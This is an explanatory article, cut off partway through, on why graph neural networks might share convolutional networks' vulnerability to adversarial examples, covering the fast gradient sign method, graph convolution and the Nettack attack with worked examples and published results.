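# Adversarial vulnerability of graph neural networks compared with that of convolutional neural networks

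## Adversarial examples in image networks, and how graph networks work

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine learning model gets it wrong, although the right answer has not changed. The term comes from research on image classifiers, and the best-known cases involve convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which were for years the standard models for recognising pictures. Graph neural networks (GNNs) instead work on items joined by links, such as papers that cite one another or accounts in a social network. Their designers borrowed much of the method from CNNs, so researchers expected GNNs to share the weakness. How far they do depends on what each kind of network computes and what an attacker can change in its input.

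### Convolutional networks

A computer stores a picture as a grid of numbers, one brightness value per pixel (three for a colour picture). A CNN passes small filters over this grid. Each filter is a block of learned numbers called weights, often three by three. At each position, the network multiplies each pixel value under the filter by the corresponding weight and adds up the products. The sums form a new grid that shows where the filter's pattern occurs. The weights are the same at every position, so a filter that detects a vertical edge in one corner can detect it anywhere in the picture. The network then applies a non-linear function to the sums, commonly the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Another layer of filters processes the resulting grids. With three-by-three filters, each value in the second layer depends on a five-by-five patch of the original pixels, and the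 patch grows with each further layer. The last layer converts the result into a probability for each class.

Training sets a network's weights by reducing a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the right class a low probability. The training procedure calculates for each weight whether raising or lowering it would reduce the loss. Attackers can use the same kind of calculation to find changes to the input that increase the loss.

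### Adversarial examples and the fast gradient sign method

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the name "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They found that tiny changes to a photograph can make a network misclassify it, although a network that classifies new photographs well would be expected to cope with changes too small to turn one object into another. Given a correctly classified image x and a wrong class l, they searched for the smallest change r that made the network assign x + r to l while keeping every pixel in its legal range. An exact solution is hard to compute, so they used an approximate optimisation routine. For every image and network they tried, it produced an adversarial example that was hard to distinguish visually from the original. For one set of randomly chosen photographs, AlexNet, a CNN, classified every altered version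 as an ostrich. The average distortion over 64 such examples was about 0.0065, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

Random noise does far less damage than adversarial changes of the same size. Szegedy and colleagues compared the two on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. The direction of a change therefore matters much more than its size. However, those digit classifiers were not convolutional, and the paper's only results for CNNs were initial qualitative experiments with AlexNet.

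Firmer numbers for CNNs came a year later, along with a much cheaper attack. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the search with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights and J the loss. The gradient ∇ₓ J has one entry per pixel, which is the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel's value increases. The sign function reduces each entry to plus or minus one, so every pixel moves by the same small amount ε in whichever direction increases the loss. The attack holds the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the image, the reverse of what training does. The attacker's budget is the largest change allowed, which here is ε per pixel.

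"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" illustrates the attack with a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, a CNN trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, labelled it "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After each pixel value was changed by ε = 0.007, GoogLeNet labelled the image "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. That ε corresponds to the smallest difference in brightness that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet labelled the added pattern by itself "nematode", not "gibbon", with 8.2% confidence.

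The panda is a single example, but Goodfellow and colleagues also ran the method on the test set of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. With ε = 0.1, a convolutional network misclassified 87.15% of the altered images and gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. This budget was larger than the panda's, at about a fifth of a standard deviation of the preprocessed pixel values. Their explanation is that many tiny changes add up because the networks behave almost linearly, an argument that is also relevant to why GNNs might be vulnerable.

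An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer t can subtract the gradient of the loss for t, which pushes the image towards t rather than just away from y (*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019). The single-step attack is far from the best available. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that the attack's inventors designed it to be fast, not optimal, and that several smaller steps within the same budget give better results. A network that withstands one attack may fall to a stronger one, so its accuracy under attack is only an upper limit on its robustness.

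### How robust image classifiers are now

The main remedy is adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples during training and teach the network to classify them correctly. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues cut a network's error on fast-gradient-sign examples from 89.4% to 17.9% this way. Since then researchers have produced a great many defended image classifiers, and RobustBench, a public leaderboard, compares them under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, set the results of 186 such models beside the accuracy of ordinary, undefended ones. For the most robust model on each of three test sets the figures are these (CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes):

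| Test set | Budget per pixel | Most robust model | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Best undefended model, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16, a CNN | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16, a CNN | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | Swin-L, a transformer | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

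A budget of 8/255 lets each pixel change by up to eight of the 255 brightness steps. Within that budget, AutoAttack changes even the best RobustBench model's answer from right to wrong on roughly 18 of every 100 CIFAR-10 images. Defended models also lose accuracy on unaltered images, and the loss is large on CIFAR-100. The newest entry on RobustBench dates from 2024, so a better model may exist. The ImageNet leader is a transformer, which relates parts of the picture to each other by learned attention, rather than a CNN. The weakness remains more than a decade after its discovery. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still seeks to explain it, and defines adversarial perturbations much as Szegedy and colleagues did, as small, well-crafted changes to a natural input that make the network give the wrong output.

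### Graphs and node classification

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. In Cora, a citation network widely used in GNN research, the 2,708 nodes are documents and the 5,429 edges are citation links. Kipf and Welling (2016) used Cora in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* to test the graph convolutional network (GCN), the GNN that most later work on attacks focuses on.

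Two tables of numbers describe such a graph. The feature matrix X has a row for each paper and a column for each of 1,433 words, and each entry records whether the word occurs in the paper. The adjacency matrix A has a row and a column for each paper, with a 1 where two papers share a link and a 0 elsewhere. Kipf and Welling ignored the direction of citations, so their A is symmetric. Nearly all its entries are 0, because only 5,429 of some 3.7 million possible pairs of papers have a link, or about four links per paper. The number of edges at a node is its degree.

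In node classification, a model predicts the class of each node when only some labels are known. Each paper in the Cora citation network belongs to one of seven classes. Kipf and Welling trained their model on 20 labelled papers per class, 140 in all, and measured its accuracy on 1,000 others. With so few labels, the edges carry a lot of the information, because papers tend to cite others on the same subject. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) compares a GCN with a fully connected network, which has no access to the edges. With two layers each, the GCN reached an accuracy of 0.798 and the fully connected network 0.559. The GCN's advantage depends on the edges, which an attacker may be able to change.

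### The graph convolutional layer

One layer of a GCN computes

H′ = σ(D̃^(−1/2) Ã D̃^(−1/2) H W)

This is easiest to read from the right. H is a table with one row of numbers for each node, describing that node as it enters the layer. In the first layer, H is X, the word table. W is a matrix of learned weights that turns each row into a new list of features. The layer uses the same W for every node, much as a CNN uses the same filter at every position of a picture.

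The layer next combines neighbouring nodes' rows by multiplying by Ã, which is the adjacency matrix A plus the identity matrix I (ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere). Adding I links every node to itself, so the multiplication replaces each node's row with the sum of its own row and its neighbours' rows. This sum alone would give nodes with many links very large numbers, and the two factors D̃^(−1/2) correct for that. D̃ is a diagonal matrix whose entry for each node is the node's degree plus one, to count its link to itself. The two factors divide node u's contribution to node v by the square root of the product of the two nodes' entries in D̃. Finally, σ is a non-linear function such as the ReLU, and H′ is the layer's output table.

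A paper with three links has the entry 4 in D̃, so its own row has weight 1/√(4·4), or 0.25, in the sum. A neighbour with eight links has the entry 9 and gets weight 1/√(4·9), about 0.17, while a neighbour with no other link has the entry 2 and gets weight 1/√(4·2), about 0.35. Each heavily linked neighbour therefore counts for less than one with few links. The weights depend only on the degrees, not on what the papers contain. If someone adds a fourth link to the paper, its entry rises to 5, the new neighbour's row enters the sum, and the weight of every existing row shrinks.

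Kipf and Welling stacked two such layers:

Z = softmax(Â ReLU(Â X W₀) W₁)

where Â abbreviates D̃^(−1/2) Ã D̃^(−1/2), W₀ and W₁ are the weights of the two layers, and softmax turns each row into probabilities for the classes. Suppose paper a has a link to paper b, and b has one to paper c, but a and c have none to each other. In the first layer, b's row takes in the words of c. In the second, a's row takes in b's row, which by now contains something of c. A change to the words of c can therefore alter the class probabilities of a, two steps away, though with a single layer it could not. Each further layer extends the reach by one step, so that a network of k layers draws on everything within k steps of a node.

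### What an attacker can change

An attacker can tamper with both of the tables that represent a graph. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, call changes to A structure attacks and changes to X feature attacks. In a citation network, a structure attack adds or removes a link between papers, and a feature attack adds or removes a word. They require the number of altered entries in X plus the number of altered edges to stay within a budget Δ.

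The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel of an image slightly, but an edge in a graph is either present or absent, so the attacker has to pick a few entries of the adjacency matrix and flip them completely. It is also harder to check that the change is small, because people can compare two photographs by eye but cannot spot a new edge in a graph of thousands of nodes. Zügner and colleagues therefore impose statistical conditions in addition to the budget. For instance, the altered graph must keep a degree distribution that a statistical test cannot distinguish from the original.

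The links also let an attacker change how a model classifies a node by manipulating only other nodes. To make a trained image classifier misread a particular photograph, an attacker has to alter that photograph. In a graph, a fraudster could hijack some accounts to change how a model classifies another account. Zügner and colleagues call this an influencer attack, as opposed to a direct attack on the target itself. When the attacker changes only features and the model is a fixed two-layer GCN, the manipulated nodes must lie within two steps of the target.

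Attacks also differ in timing. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the input to a trained model whose weights stay fixed. In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters the training data before the developer trains a model on them. The two are usually easy to distinguish with photographs, because the pictures a classifier is used on were not in its training set.

On a graph like Cora, tampering with a test input before training can also tamper with the training data. Kipf and Welling trained their model on the labels of 140 papers, but on the words and links of all 2,708. The loss adds up errors over the labelled papers only, but the prediction for each labelled paper draws on every paper within two steps of it, and most of those have no label. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* describes the convolution as mixing the features of unlabelled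 nodes with those of nearby labelled ones. Some of these unlabelled papers are later used to test the model, so altering one of them before training also changes the loss used to set the weights W₀ and W₁.

Zügner and colleagues concluded that the usual division suits this setting badly, and that assuming fixed weights is unrealistic when the developer trains on the same graph that the attacker has changed. In their main formulation, the attacker alters the graph, the model trains on it from scratch, and the prediction for the target is then judged right or wrong. This is much harder to optimise, because each candidate change in principle requires retraining the model. They keep the evasion attack, which leaves the weights fixed, as a simpler variant, and it remains a fair description of a model that is trained once and then used while the graph changes. Two teams can therefore make identical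 changes to the same graph and report different accuracies because one trained its model before the changes and the other trained afterwards.

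## Why the resemblance suggested a shared weakness

The argument for expecting adversarial examples on graphs is that CNNs have them and graph convolution is adapted from image convolution, so whatever makes CNNs fragile probably carried over. Zügner and colleagues motivated their work in a 2018 conference presentation with a photograph of a tabby cat that a model labelled guacamole after an imperceptible change. In *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019) likewise started from the fragility of deep learning in general and called GCNs "no exception".

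The argument could fail if adapting convolution to graphs removed the property that makes CNNs vulnerable, or if that vulnerability has little to do with convolution.

### From image filters to graph filters

A CNN can slide a filter over a picture because every pixel has a neighbour above, below, to the left and to the right. *Spectral Networks and Deep Locally Connected Networks on Graphs* (Bruna, Szlam and colleagues, 2013) describes what the network gains from this regularity. It can reuse a filter's weights from place to place, use small filters because the grid defines distances, and shrink the picture between layers because the grid divides neatly into coarser blocks. Graphs have fairly natural substitutes for distances and blocks, since edges show which nodes are close and clustering algorithms can group them. They have no such substitute for shifting a filter, because there is no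 obvious way to move it from a node with three neighbours to a node with forty.

Bruna and colleagues got round this with a different description of convolution. The Fourier transform writes a picture as a sum of waves, and convolving the picture with a filter multiplies each wave by some number. A graph therefore needs its own equivalent of waves. They took these from the graph Laplacian, L = D − A, where D is the diagonal matrix of degrees. If every node carries a number, multiplying by L gives each node the sum of the differences between its number and its neighbours' numbers. The eigenvectors of L are the patterns that L only rescales. Patterns with small eigenvalues vary gently from node to neighbour, and those with large eigenvalues vary sharply. On a regular grid they are the ordinary Fourier waves. A filter then computes

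y = U g(Λ) Uᵀ x

where x holds one number per node, the columns of U are the eigenvectors and Λ contains the eigenvalues. Uᵀ splits x into the patterns, g(Λ) multiplies each pattern by a learned factor, and U adds them up again.

This construction recovers a standard convolutional network when it is applied to natural images with correlations between pixels as edge weights. But Bruna and colleagues warned that on an irregular graph, a filter may no longer behave like a template that is moved from node to node and compared with each location.

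The method was also expensive. It needed up to one factor per eigenvector, and multiplying by U is slow on a large graph. Defferrard, Bresson and Vandergheynst (2016), in *Convolutional Neural Networks on Graphs with Fast Localized Spectral Filtering*, made the filter a polynomial in L instead:

y = θ₀x + θ₁Lx + θ₂L²x + … + θ_{K−1}L^{K−1}x

L connects a node only to itself and its neighbours, L² reaches nodes up to two steps away, and so on, so the filter stays within K − 1 steps of each node. It has K parameters regardless of the graph's size, and using it doesn't require computing the eigenvectors of L.

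Kipf and Welling cut the polynomial off after the first power. Using a version of L normalised by degree, and approximating its largest eigenvalue as 2, they obtained

y = θ₀x − θ₁D^(−1/2)AD^(−1/2)x

which has one parameter for the node itself and one for all its neighbours. To limit overfitting and save computation, they then merged the two by setting θ = θ₀ = −θ₁:

y = θ(I + D^(−1/2)AD^(−1/2))x

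Repeated multiplication by this matrix can make the numbers in a deep network explode or vanish. The GCN therefore adds each node's link to itself before normalising rather than after, which gives the matrix Â of the GCN layer. With several features per node, θ becomes the weight matrix W. The GCN derives from image convolution, but the last two simplifications left its filter with much less freedom.

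*Theoretical Motivations*, a textbook chapter on GNNs, traces them to convolution, but also to message-passing algorithms for probabilistic inference and to the Weisfeiler–Lehman test, which checks whether two graphs might have the same structure. Kipf and Welling also interpret their layer in terms of that test. The argument that GNNs inherited a weakness from CNNs therefore applies to only some GNNs.

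### A GCN on a pixel grid

A picture is itself a graph of a very regular kind. *Understanding Convolutions on Graphs* treats each pixel as a node whose features are its red, green and blue values. Suppose each pixel has an edge to the eight pixels around it. Thanou (2021), in lecture slides from the University of Oxford, writes a CNN layer with a 3×3 filter as

h′ = σ(W₀h₀ + W₁h₁ + … + W₈h₈)

where h₀ to h₈ are the features of the nine pixels under the filter. Each position has its own weights, so the pixel on the left can count differently from the pixel on the right.

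A GCN layer can run on the same grid. Away from the border every pixel has degree 8, so its entry in D̃ is 9 and each of the nine pixels gets weight 1/√(9·9), or 1/9. The layer computes

h′ = σ(W(h₀ + h₁ + … + h₈)/9)

This is a 3×3 convolution in which all nine weight matrices are the same. It blurs the picture and then mixes the colour channels.

A vertical edge illustrates the difference. Suppose a 3×3 patch is dark (0) on the left, grey (0.5) in the middle and bright (1) on the right. A convolutional filter with weights of −1 in its left column, 0 in the middle and +1 on the right outputs 3 on this patch and −3 on its mirror image. The GCN averages the nine pixels and gets 0.5 both times. Adding layers to the GCN does not restore the distinction between left and right, because mirroring the picture only mirrors the output of every layer.

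Niepert and García-Durán (2018), in *Towards a Spectrum of Graph Convolutional Networks*, identified the same limitation. A GCN pools all the neighbours before it applies any learned weights, so they proposed first sorting the neighbours into groups and giving each group its own weights. On a grid, nine groups of one pixel each make the layer identical to a 3×3 image convolution, apart from a fixed reordering of the positions. Their paper describes work in progress, with only a brief proof sketch and no experiments.

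Losing direction does not always reduce accuracy much. Defferrard and colleagues tested their polynomial network on MNIST digits, using a graph that joined each pixel to its nearest neighbours. It classified 99.14% correctly, compared with 99.33% for a CNN of the same design, and they suggested that the missing directions might explain the small gap. Accuracy dropped to 95.39% when they used random edges instead of the grid. Their filters were more flexible than a GCN's, because each had 25 coefficients and could treat near and distant pixels differently. The network also had a fully connected layer near the end, with separate weights for different parts of the picture.

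Graph neural networks, like convolutional neural networks, perform a local computation that uses the same weights everywhere. Whether they also share convolutional networks' adversarial vulnerability depends on what causes it.

### Near-linear behaviour in many dimensions

Goodfellow and colleagues gave an explanation that needs no convolution at all. Consider a linear model that multiplies each input xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the products to get a score. An attacker who may change every input by at most ε should raise those with positive weights and lower those with negative ones. Every change then pushes the score the same way, and the total shift is

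ε · m · n

where n is the number of inputs and m the average absolute weight. With 10,000 inputs, an average absolute weight of 0.01 and a change of 0.01 per input, each input contributes only 0.0001, but together they shift the score by 1. If the score is the log-odds of one of two classes, a shift of 1 is enough to take the probability of that class from 62% to 38%.

Random changes mostly cancel. If all the weights are 0.01 in size and the attacker picks the direction of each change by tossing a coin, the typical shift is about 0.01, a hundred times smaller than the shift from the best attack. This fits the earlier finding that random noise does far less damage than adversarial changes of the same size. The number of inputs also matters. With 100 inputs instead of 10,000, even the best attack would shift the score by only 0.01.

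Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough to be vulnerable to small perturbations, partly because designers choose functions such as the ReLU that make networks easy to train. Their best evidence comes from models with no hidden layers. A logistic regression trained to tell handwritten threes from sevens had an error rate of 1.6%, which the fast gradient sign method raised to 99% with ε = 0.25. For such a model, the method finds the most damaging perturbation within that limit exactly. The model also has no convolutional filters, so they cannot explain its vulnerability.

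If this explanation is right, the resemblance between CNNs and GCNs matters less than it seemed, but there is more reason to expect GCNs to be vulnerable. A GCN usually has few layers and a single ReLU between them. Zügner and colleagues removed even that ReLU from the simplified model they use to compute their attacks, which leaves scores of the form Â²XW. With the edges fixed, these scores are exactly linear in the node features X. A GCN whose nodes carry thousands of continuous measurements therefore meets the conditions of the worked example.

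Pooling reduces the effect of altering a single node's features. Suppose a node has three neighbours, each of which also has three links. A single linear layer then gives a weight of 0.25 to the node's own features and to those of each neighbour. An attacker who alters only the node's own 10,000 features, as in the example, shifts its score by 0.25 instead of 1. An attacker who can also alter the neighbours' features in the same way shifts it by the full 1.

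The explanation applies less well to the word features of a citation network. A word is either present or absent, so an attacker has to flip a few of the 1,433 entries completely instead of changing each by 0.01. Gradients also become less reliable for predicting the effect of a change. Wu and colleagues give the example of a ReLU. Raising its input from 0 to 1 raises its output by 1, yet the gradient computed at 0 is 0, so an attacker who looks only at the gradient would conclude that the change does nothing. Wu and colleagues instead use an average of gradients along the path between 0 and 1. Discrete features therefore make attacks harder to compute without making the model safe.

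### Predictive but fragile features

In a rival account, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attribute adversarial examples to non-robust features in the data. These are patterns that predict the class well but that people do not recognise, and a small change to the input can destroy or reverse them. Training a network only for accuracy favours these features because they improve its predictions.

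The evidence comes from altered training sets. In one version, each image is altered by an attack and labelled with the wrong class that the attack targeted, so only the fragile features can predict the label. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) summarises the results: training sets containing only fragile features still produce good classifiers, and training sets containing only robust features produce models that resist attack without adversarial training. The paper also questions whether the fragile features are really useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) accepts that networks can learn these features but argues that some adversarial examples do not use them and instead exploit blind spots in a particular set of weights.

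On this account too, a graph model's vulnerability depends on what the data contain rather than on how closely the model resembles a CNN. Links in a citation network are plausible candidates for fragile features. They are highly predictive, as the GCN's large advantage over a network without edges showed, and someone who can add a citation can alter them easily. Unlike with the patterns that Ilyas and colleagues describe, people understand why a citation helps predict a paper's subject. Some node features may also be fragile, but results on photographs cannot show that they are.

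More recently, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposed superposition as the cause of adversarial vulnerability. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features interfere with each other and an attacker can use one to disturb another. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) concludes that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability, and presents it as a complement to the older explanations. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects superposition to non-robust features, which adversarial training discards, leaving the network with fewer features to represent. The paper still describes the origins of adversarial examples as an open question. A GCN that compresses 1,433 words into a narrow hidden layer could suffer from the same interference,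 but this is a conjecture.

None of these explanations involves anything specific to image filters, so it matters less that a GCN lacks directional filters. Two models could also share the weakness without sharing an architecture.

### Edges have no counterpart in a picture

A CNN's designer fixes which pixels count as neighbours, and an attacker who edits a photograph cannot change that. In a GCN, the input specifies which nodes are neighbours, so an attacker can change it. The linear explanation, in which thousands of tiny changes add up, does little to explain structure attacks, because an attacker cannot change an edge slightly.

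A single new edge can still have a large effect, because it adds another node's whole feature vector to the sum. Wu and colleagues point out that adding or removing an edge affects every feature dimension during aggregation, while changing one feature affects only one dimension, and other neighbours can easily mask that change if the node has many of them.

In the example of the node with three neighbours, suppose the words of each of the four papers contribute a score of +1 for the correct class, so that the layer's weighted sum is 1. An attacker then adds edges to papers on another subject, each of which contributes −1 and has no other links. With the weights recalculated for the new degrees, one new edge lowers the score to 0.55, a second to 0.20 and a third to −0.09, which flips the prediction. Three edges are a tiny fraction of the 3.7 million possible pairs of papers in Cora, but they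 double the number of links this paper has.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks*, attribute the success of structure attacks to this weighted averaging. They measure an average's robustness by its breakdown point, roughly the share of bad values it can tolerate before its result becomes arbitrarily wrong. A weighted mean has a low breakdown point, so a single injected edge can change the output dramatically. In Cora, word features are only 0 or 1, which limits the damage from one edge, and the example above needed three edges.

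Wu and colleagues also trace the problem to local aggregation and contrast GCNs with image CNNs, which often have more layers and parameters. If they are right, successful structure attacks on GCNs would not show that GCNs fail for the same reason as CNNs.

### Two opposed expectations in 2018

In the introduction to their 2018 paper, Zügner and colleagues say it was "not foreseeable" whether GNNs would be vulnerable to adversarial attacks. They give one reason to expect GNNs to be more robust than other networks and another to expect them to be less robust.

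One reason to hope that a GCN would resist attack is that it bases each prediction on many nodes, which could dilute the effect of a corrupted one. On a pixel grid, if an attacker changes one pixel by ε, the average over nine pixels changes by only ε/9. Changes that alternate between +ε and −ε across neighboring pixels also largely cancel. Similarly, in a citation graph, one misleading citation should be unlikely to change the predicted subject of a paper with a hundred links to papers on its own subject.

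However, this protection is weakest against an attacker who coordinates the changes. If all nine pixels move by ε in the same direction, their average also moves by ε, and the blur offers no protection. Adversarial changes are coordinated by design, so a model's ability to average out random errors is little evidence that it will withstand an attack.

The pessimistic view is that the links that pool information also spread errors. One manipulated node could cause mistakes at every node within its reach, and if the model trains on the altered graph, the damage could spread through the learned weights to predictions anywhere.

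Both effects follow from the same weighted sum, and which one is stronger depends on the graph, the degrees of the nodes involved and what the attacker can change. The known vulnerability of CNNs gave researchers good reason to test GNNs, especially since spammers and fraudsters already operate on the kinds of network where people might use GNNs. But only experiments could show whether a realistic attack budget would be enough to change a GCN's predictions, or whether pooling would offset the attacker's changes.

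## The first attack experiments on graph networks

In 2018, two groups working in parallel published attacks on graph neural networks, and both found that small changes to a graph's edges cause these networks to make errors. Two papers from 2019 extended this work, one by attacking a whole graph at once and the other by examining what the harmful changes have in common. The exact figures call for some caution. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026) criticises earlier work in the field for using fixed model settings, single splits of the data or narrow sets of targets.

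### How Nettack chooses its changes

Zügner and colleagues' algorithm, Nettack, attacks one target node at a time. The attacker knows the graph, the node features and the training labels, but needs no access to the model under attack. Instead, Nettack computes its changes on a surrogate model that the attacker trains on the unaltered graph.

The surrogate is the linear model Â²XW, a two-layer GCN without its ReLU, where W is the product of the two weight matrices. It also omits the softmax, because the attacker only needs to know which class scores highest. Each row of XW contains the scores that one node's own words contribute to each class. The target's row of Â² contains the weight of every node within two steps of the target, including the target itself. Multiplying this row by XW gives the target's class scores. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of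 any other class, and the surrogate misclassifies the target when the margin is below zero.

Nettack then repeats three steps:

1. It lists every change that the rules allow. In a direct attack, these are adding or removing a link at the target and adding or removing one of the target's words.
2. It calculates what the target's margin would be after each change.
3. It makes the change that lowers the margin most, and starts again from the altered graph until the budget runs out.

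This is a greedy search, since it makes the best single change at each step and never undoes one. It may therefore miss a pair of changes that would do more damage together than the ones it picked.

The calculation in step 2 is exact for the surrogate. When the attacker changes a word, the effect is a weight from Â² times a difference between two entries of W. When the attacker changes a link, XW stays fixed and only the weights in Â² change. Zügner and colleagues derived a formula that updates each of these weights in constant time, so Nettack does not have to multiply the matrices again for every possible link.

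Nettack keeps W at its original value throughout, so it does not try to predict how training on the altered graph will change the real model's weights. The experiments had to test whether its attacks still work after retraining.

### A worked example

Suppose there are two classes, and give each node a single score, its contribution to the correct class minus its contribution to the wrong one. The target v has one neighbour, u, which has no other links. Both score +1. Each has the entry 2 in D̃, so all four entries of Â are 1/2, and so are all four entries of Â². The margin is

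0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1

Now the attacker links v to an isolated node w, whose words point strongly to the wrong class and give it a score of −3. The entry in D̃ rises to 3 for v, while u and w each have 2. In v's row of Â, the weight of v itself becomes 1/√(3·3), or 0.333, and the weights of u and w are both 1/√(3·2), or 0.408. Each entry of Â² adds up the two-step routes between two nodes, where staying put counts as a step:

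- from v to v: 0.333² + 0.408² + 0.408² = 0.444
- from v to u: 0.333 × 0.408 + 0.408 × 0.5 = 0.340
- from v to w: the same, 0.340

The new margin is

0.444 × 1 + 0.340 × 1 + 0.340 × (−3) ≈ −0.24

One link flipped the prediction, partly by bringing in w's score and partly by reducing the combined weight of v and u from 1 to 0.784.

Other changes would have achieved less. Deleting the link to u leaves the margin at 1, because v then relies entirely on its own words, which also score +1. A link to an isolated node that scores −1 lowers the margin only to 0.44. So does, more or less, a link to a node that scores −3 but already has eight links to papers whose words favour neither class. That node's weight in v's row is only 0.08, and the margin stays at 0.41. Nettack would compare all these numbers and choose w. (Isolated nodes keep the arithmetic short. In the experiments, Zügner and colleagues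 used only the largest connected part of each graph.)

### Limits on degrees and words

Besides the budget, Nettack obeys two limits that are meant to keep its changes unnoticeable.

One constraint concerns the degree distribution, which in many real networks roughly follows a power law, with many nodes of low degree and a few of very high degree. Nettack fits one power law to the degrees of the original graph, another to those of the altered graph and a third to both sets combined. It then calculates how much better the two separate laws fit than the shared one. The resulting statistic has to stay below about 0.004. This threshold is strict, because two sets of degrees drawn from the same power law would exceed it 95% of the time. The Technical University of Munich, where the authors worked, lists a sign error in the published formula for this test, which has since been corrected in the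 paper and the code.

The other limit concerns words. An attacker may delete any word from a paper, but may add one only if it fits with the words already there. To decide this, Zügner and colleagues linked every two words that occur together in at least one paper. For a paper with the set of words S, a candidate word i gets the value

p(i | S) = (1/|S|) Σ E_ij / d_j

where the sum runs over the words j in S, E_ij is 1 if i and j have a link and 0 otherwise, and d_j is the number of words linked to j. This is the probability of arriving at i by picking one of the paper's words at random and following one of its links at random. Dividing by d_j gives little credit for co-occurring with a word that turns up everywhere. The attacker may add i only if the value exceeds half of the highest value possible for that paper.

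With the limit, the words that Nettack most often inserted into papers on neural networks included "probabilistic", "bayesian" and "inference". Without it, they included "efforts" and "david", although no paper of that class in the original data contained "david".

Neither limit hindered the attack much. When Nettack could alter both links and words, it needed about three changes on average to make the surrogate misclassify a node. Changes to links did more damage than changes to words.

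### Results on single targets

The main experiments used three graphs: Cora-ML, a citation network closely related to Cora and labelled "Cora" in the results; Citeseer, another citation network; and PolBlogs, a network of political blogs without word features. For each graph, Zügner and colleagues drew five random splits into labelled and unlabelled nodes. In each split, they picked 40 targets that the surrogate had classified correctly: the ten with the highest margins, the ten with the lowest, and twenty others at random. The budget for each attack was the target's degree plus two changes. After each attack, they trained a GCN from scratch on the altered graph ten times and counted how often it classified the target correctly.

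| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Nettack on the target itself | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Gradient method on the target itself | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| Random new edges to other classes | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Nettack on neighbours only | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.86 |

On Cora-ML, the share of correct predictions fell from 0.90 to 0.01. Changes computed on a crude surrogate, a linear model with fixed weights, also worked against a GCN with a ReLU and newly trained weights. The altered graphs also worsened the predictions of two other kinds of model, Column Networks and DeepWalk.

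The random attack adds links between the target and randomly chosen nodes of other classes. It is a stronger attack than adding random noise to a photograph, because the attacker has to know the true classes. It still left 61% of the Cora-ML predictions correct, so the choice of changes matters far more than their number, as it does with images.

The last row gives the results of influencer attacks, in which Nettack could alter only five randomly chosen neighbours of the target. On Cora-ML this still reduced the share of correct predictions from 0.90 to 0.67. On PolBlogs it had much less effect.

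Nettack could also work with partial knowledge of the graph. Its direct attacks still did considerable damage when it had data on only the tenth of the graph nearest to the target, but its attacks through neighbours needed about three quarters of the graph.

The budget allowed five changes to a paper with three links, enough to give it more new links than it had old ones, and it is unclear whether such a paper should keep its old label. The budget also makes it harder to judge how much having many neighbours protects a node. Under Nettack, 0.3% of predictions stayed correct among targets with one to five links, and 5% among those with more than a hundred. This small gap may understate the protection, because the attacker could make over a hundred changes to each target in the second group but at most seven in the first. Under a fixed budget of, say, five changes, the gap could be much larger.

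### Why gradients mislead on edges

The gradient method in the table adapts the fast gradient sign method to links. It treats each entry of the adjacency matrix as a continuous variable, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to it, and flips the entries predicted to increase the loss most. The gradient is only reliable for small changes, but adding a link changes an entry from 0 to 1, so the predicted loss may be far from the true loss.

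In the worked example, the estimate is far off. Suppose the link between v and w could have any strength a between 0 and 1. At a = 0, the margin is 1 and falls at a rate of 3.8 per unit of a. Extending that slope to a = 1 predicts a margin of 1 − 3.8 = −2.8, but the true value is −0.24. The margin falls steeply at first and is already close to zero by a = 0.5. The fall then slows because a stronger link also raises the degrees of both nodes it connects, and the GCN divides by those degrees.

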